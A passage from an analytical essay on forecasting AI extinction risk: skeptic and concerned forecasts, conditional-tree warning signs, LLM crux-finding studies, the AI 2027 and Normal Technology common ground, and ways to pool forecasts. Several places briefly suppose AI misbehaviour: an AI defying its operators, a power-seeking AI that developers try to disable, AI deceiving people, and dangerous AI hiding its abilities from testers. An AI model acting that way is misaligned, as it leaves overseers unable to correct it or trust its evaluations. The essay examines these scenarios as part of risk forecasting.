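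The summary does compare the two groups on a much smaller disaster, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median superforecaster gave this a 70% chance and the median expert 62%, so superforecasters evidently don't doubt that AI can do serious harm. But someone could give a disaster of this size a 70% chance and extinction almost none, as many of the 2023 skeptics probably would.

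The panel's experts also seem closer to the skeptics than to the concerned group on economic growth. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, a survey from June and July 2026, the median expert expected rapid AI progress to raise growth in rich countries to 5% in 2050, and gave only a one-in-ten chance of 10% or more. In 2023, the median concerned participant gave a 43% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in at least one year by 2070, while the median skeptic gave 2%. Very high growth is less likely in one specified year than in at least one of many, but the panel's experts were already assuming that AI would match the best humans by 2030.

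The catastrophe forecasts suggest that changing one's mind about AI progress may change a forecast of risk only a little. Suppose someone accepts the experts' figures for 2100 and, for simplicity, ignores every scenario between slow and rapid progress. If they raise the chance of rapid progress from 20% to 40%, their forecast of catastrophe rises from 3.6% to 5.2%. Even if they became certain of rapid progress, it would rise only to 10%. For a larger change, they would have to change their mind about how dangerous such AI would be, and the panel's published results don't show whether superforecasters have done that.

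## Can any procedure make the two sides agree on what an event means?

Forecasters could still argue about what the answers to the 2023 questions mean. The simplest remedy is for each side to write down how it would interpret each possible answer before the answers are known.

### Committing to an update in advance

A forecaster can commit in advance to what an event would mean by stating how likely it is, and what their long-term forecast will be if it happens and if it doesn't. Anyone can then compare the promised change with the actual one. People don't always keep such promises, as Tetlock found with political experts.

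Forecasters can sometimes be right to break a commitment about how they will interpret an event, because the event can satisfy a question's wording without being what anyone had in mind. In a related project, an AI expert named a warning sign in which AI locks many people out of some important part of life, causes significant harm, and meets an inadequate response. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) turned this into a question that could resolve yes in several ways. One was for AI systems to keep at least 1% of a country's people from accessing a non-trivial share of their money for a year.

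For comparison, they noted that British banks froze nearly 800,000 accounts in 2019 and 2020 over possible financial crime. If each account had a different owner, that would be about 1.2% of the population. So an overly strict fraud filter could cause the question to resolve as yes if the freezes lasted long enough, and few people would see that as a step toward extinction. The final wording did not require significant harm or an inadequate response.

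Stricter wording can exclude real warnings or make a yes so unlikely that nobody learns anything from the question. It would probably be better to ask for separate forecasts for different kinds of yes, such as one involving a fraud filter and one involving an AI that defies its operators, and to name a judge whom both sides trust to decide which kind occurred.

Committing to an interpretation in advance stops people from changing it afterward, but it doesn't make the two sides' interpretations match. Blake, the skeptic who would have gone from 0.20% to 0.22% after a positive METR finding, could update exactly as promised and remain about as far from the concerned group as before.

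### Conditional trees

A conditional tree is a diagram in which each event changes the probability of later ones. Here the final event is human extinction from AI by 2100. To build the trees, McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each person forecast the probability of extinction, then usually looked for increasingly strong warning signs, often for 2030, 2050 and 2070. They had to consider each sign at least 10% likely, in some cases assuming that an earlier one had appeared. The team offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview led to one of the most valuable questions.

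The interviews produced 75 questions. Eight superforecasters, all skeptics from the 2023 study, spent about a minute on each, and the team used their answers to help shorten the list. The superforecasters then spent around 20 minutes on each remaining question. Eleven concerned experts each answered three or six questions.

Judging by the superforecasters' answers, the tree questions about 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold (p = 0.025). For later dates they were eleven times as informative, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.10).

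The comparison is biased toward the trees, because the team screened most of its own questions for informativeness but picked the platform questions for popularity. Two tree questions chosen at random from the bottom half of the screening averaged 0.14% of the maximum possible value of information, about the same as the platform questions' 0.12%. The interviews may therefore have contributed less than the screening did. But the screening was unreliable, since it had rejected the question that later scored highest.

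Individual answers also had a large effect on the scores. The top question for 2030, about people losing access to money and other necessities, got most of its score from one superforecaster, who gave this event a 0.5% chance but would have raised their forecast of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened.

The table shows how much some of these events would multiply the average person's forecast of extinction. A number below 1 means the event would lower the forecast.

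| Event | Skeptical superforecasters | Concerned experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI shuts many people out of money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs by 2030 | 13.4 | 1.9 |
| By 2030, experts expect cheap pathogens able to cause extinction to become feasible | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| Developers try to disable an expensive AI that seeks power by 2050 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| AI spending is high but safety indicators are poor by 2070 | 1.3 | 4.2 |
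| No AI is both generally capable and aligned by 2070 | 0.8 | 1.5 |

The groups read two of these events in opposite directions. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters took the absence of an aligned, capable AI by 2070 to mean that nobody had built a capable one. The experts were presumably thinking of a capable AI that wasn't aligned. Only four to eight people in each group answered each question, so some of these differences are probably noise.

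The trees did fill one gap in the 2023 study, which didn't cover combinations of events. Seven of the superforecasters considered all 16 combinations of four events: AI shutting people out of necessities, cheap extinction-level pathogens, developers trying to disable a power-seeking AI, and AI unintentionally killing more than a million people without an adequate response. Their average forecast of extinction was 0.94%, which would rise to about 10% if all four events happened and fall to about 0.3% if none did.

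A bad enough series of events would bring these skeptics fairly close to the concerned experts' average of 17%. But nobody asked the concerned experts about the same combinations of events, and their forecasts would probably rise too.

Two of the seven had become more worried by the time they did this exercise in early 2024. One had raised their estimate from 0.1% to 0.4% since July 2023 and the other from 1% to 4.2%, because of either the news or the exercise. The other five hadn't changed theirs.

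Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) opened ten of the questions to the public. McCaslin and colleagues also suggest surveying their participants again once the 2030 questions have answers, to see whether they update as they predicted. That survey may come too early to test the concerned experts, who expected to learn about nine times as much from the questions about 2050 to 2070 as from those about 2030.

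### Can language models find the real disagreement?

Interviewing experts to find cruxes is slow and expensive, so it would help if a language model could find them. Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, tested whether models can at least predict their own. They had models forecast each of 59 college basketball games and 15 Metaculus events many times. A model's reasoning differs between runs, and the researchers defined a crux as a factual question on which two runs disagree and whose answer could have changed the conclusion.

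They compared three ways of finding cruxes: asking a model to predict them beforehand, extracting them from one finished forecast, and comparing many finished forecasts two at a time. To see whether the model's predictions matched the actual disagreements, they combined the two lists of questions, grouped questions that the same answer would settle, and counted the groups containing questions from both.

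For basketball, only 13.4% of the groups contained questions from both lists, compared with 39.2% when the researchers randomly shuffled which list each question belonged to. For the Metaculus events, the figures were 39.9% and 70.9%. Before a game between Iowa State and Kentucky, for example, a model predicted that its forecasts would disagree about whether free throws would be decisive, but one real disagreement was about whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game.

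The shuffled figure is how much two lists would overlap if they came from the same source, so falling below it is less serious than it sounds. Still, the model's predictions were clearly a poor substitute for looking at what its forecasts disagreed about. Cruxes from a single finished forecast came closer to the shuffled figure, with an overlap of 18.8% against 25.1% for basketball and no shortfall for the Metaculus events.

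The models making the predictions were mostly small, and for the Metaculus events they didn't have access to the web searches that the forecasts relied on. Reber and colleagues also counted every crux equally, so a model could lose points for missing a trivial one. But they cite a benchmark, CruxBench, that measures the importance of a model's chosen question by how far the answer moves a prediction market. The best model scored 0.016 bits, not much better than the 0.007 from picking a moment at random.

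People may have the same trouble when they name their own cruxes, as the 2023 participants had to do. Researchers could instead use a model to compare each skeptic's written reasons with each concerned participant's, for a total of 121 pairs, and list the facts on which they differ. Basketball forecasts are weak evidence that this would work. Two people can also agree on every fact on the list and still disagree about what those facts mean for 2100.

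*AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, June 2026) reports that language models also helped two camps of scientists test competing explanations for why people overestimate the share of minority faces in a display. The models extracted each camp's claims, identified the main disagreements and proposed experiments, which the scientists refined and ran. People overestimated the share even more when the faces belonged to a group that was also a minority in their own community. The two camps' levels of confidence in the key hypotheses were closer after they saw the results.

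Mellers and colleagues didn't compare this with an ordinary adversarial collaboration, so we don't know how much the models helped. The convergence came after new data, and nobody can run an experiment on whether AI will cause extinction by 2100. Mellers and colleagues also suggest that an AI tool can serve as an impartial observer, but someone who thinks AI systems may deceive people has a good reason to reject one as a referee in this debate.

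### What opponents agreed on in public

Two widely read essays from April 2025 describe very different futures. *AI 2027* forecasts that AI will transform the world within about a decade, with progress accelerating once AI automates AI research. *AI as Normal Technology* forecasts gradual change, as with electricity or the internet.

That July, an author of each essay and the researcher Nicholas Carlini attended a two-day workshop at CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University. They looked for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Carlini then drafted a joint statement, which both writing teams revised until it represented their views. The result was *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025).

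The paper's eleven points cover both forecasts and policy. All five authors thought AI would remain a normal technology until "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do almost everything top humans can, faster and more cheaply. They agreed that the world would not be normal if strong AGI arrived within a decade. They expected AI to match experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years, but thought that in 2029 it might still fail at booking a flight.

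They also expected that AI would probably still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. This shared prediction already looks too cautious, because Live Science reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem.

On policy, they agreed that current AI should not control critical systems, that outside auditors should test advanced models, and that whistleblowers need more protection. They wanted governments to build technical expertise and to watch for rapid AI progress that a company keeps secret.

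The two sides left open most of what matters for the long-term forecasts. *AI 2027* predicted that strong AGI would more likely than not arrive within a decade, while its opponents thought that building it would require slow feedback from the real world. The two sides also disagreed about whether people could control superhuman AI without first solving alignment.

Agreement about the near future makes the long-term dispute harder to settle, because events both sides expect can't show which is right. Kapoor and colleagues said they were working on measures that would distinguish the two futures early. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the *AI 2027* side, calls the main disagreement "paradigmatic". It predicts that AI will begin improving itself within two to ten years and will then overcome the limits the other side describes. *A guide to understanding AI as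 normal technology*, from the opposing side, warns that a middle ground is hard to find.

*Normal Technology* makes one unusually clear commitment. It accepts that its view will have failed or stopped being useful if someone develops and deploys strong AGI within the decade. But it also says that whether a system counts as AGI depends partly on the system's environment, so the two sides could still argue about whether AGI had arrived.

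### Should a decision-maker average the forecasts?

Governments can't wait for the two sides to agree. One option is to average the final 2023 medians of 0.12% and 20%, which gives about 10%. But *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a CSET paper (Lohn, 2026), suggests logarithmic pooling for experts who have judged the same evidence. With two equally weighted groups, this means taking the geometric mean of their odds, which gives 1.7%.

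If both groups agreed that an event had a likelihood ratio of 3, a decision-maker could update the pooled forecast or pool the updated forecasts and get 4.9% either way. With simple averaging, updating the average gives 25%, while averaging the updated forecasts gives 22%. But pooling has this advantage only when the groups agree about what the event means, which they often don't.

Simple averaging makes more sense for someone who thinks one group is right but doesn't know which. The result then depends heavily on the weights. Giving the concerned group only a tenth of the weight still produces a forecast of 2.1%, about 18 times the skeptics' own. The 2023 groups were the same size, but that is no reason to weight them equally.

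### Asking for more than one number

Lohn argues that a single probability hides how much a person doesn't know. Suppose you have seen three sides of a die, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six sides has a star, so your *Belief* in rolling a star is 1/6. At most four can have one, so the *Plausibility* of a star is 4/6. If you estimate the probability from the sides you have seen, you get 1/3.

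For AI, Lohn would have experts divide 100% among certainty that a catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. The first share is called Belief, and Plausibility is Belief plus the share for ignorance. Lohn calculates probability by dividing Belief by the sum of the two certainty shares. The example below shows how the groups' starting forecasts could come from the same Belief in catastrophe.

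| | Certain it will happen | Certain it won't | Ignorance | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptic | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 0.1% | 50.05% |
| Concerned forecaster | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 25% | 99.85% |

These two people would agree on the case for catastrophe but disagree about the case against it and about how much they know. That would be useful to learn, because new evidence should more easily change a forecast that rests mostly on ignorance. But Lohn invented the figures, and nobody asked the 2023 participants these questions.

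The results also depend heavily on the choice of formula. Another common rule splits each person's ignorance evenly between the two outcomes, which gives the same skeptic a probability of 25% and the concerned forecaster 50%. Combining experts' answers raises a similar problem. Lohn considers two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. Their combined Belief is 32% if the rest of each answer is ignorance, but only 3% or 4% if the rest is certainty that no catastrophe will happen.

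Lohn acknowledges that the variety of methods and results is an important shortcoming, and that experts have had more practice with probabilities. A government also can't use Plausibility to decide how much to spend on preventing a danger, because almost any poorly understood danger has a high Plausibility.

### Choosing actions without agreeing on the risk

The skeptic who saw no policy difference between a 1% and a 25% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity suggested looking instead for actions that both sides support. The policies in the common-ground statement are good candidates. Most are fairly cheap, and none would require companies to stop building more capable AI.

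Agreeing on a measure gets harder as its cost rises. Suppose a measure would cut the risk of everyone dying by a tenth, and a government would spend $1 million to save a life. With eight billion people alive, the measure is worth about $1 trillion at the skeptics' estimate of 0.12% and $160 trillion at the concerned group's estimate of 20%. Both sides should support it if it costs $100 billion. If it costs $5 trillion, only the concerned group should, even though both consider the risk too high. They might also disagree about whether it would work.

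The two sides could still agree on a rule to adopt the $5 trillion measure only if a particular event happens. If a positive METR finding raised a skeptic's forecast to 1%, the measure would be worth about $8 trillion to that skeptic, who should then support it. The concerned group would already have wanted the measure, so both sides could accept the rule while still disagreeing about how dangerous the finding was.

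Such a rule makes the wording problem more serious, because resolving a question as "yes" on a technicality would now cost trillions of dollars. The rule also works only if the warning comes in time, and someone who expects dangerous AI to hide its abilities from testers would have little reason to wait for a positive test.
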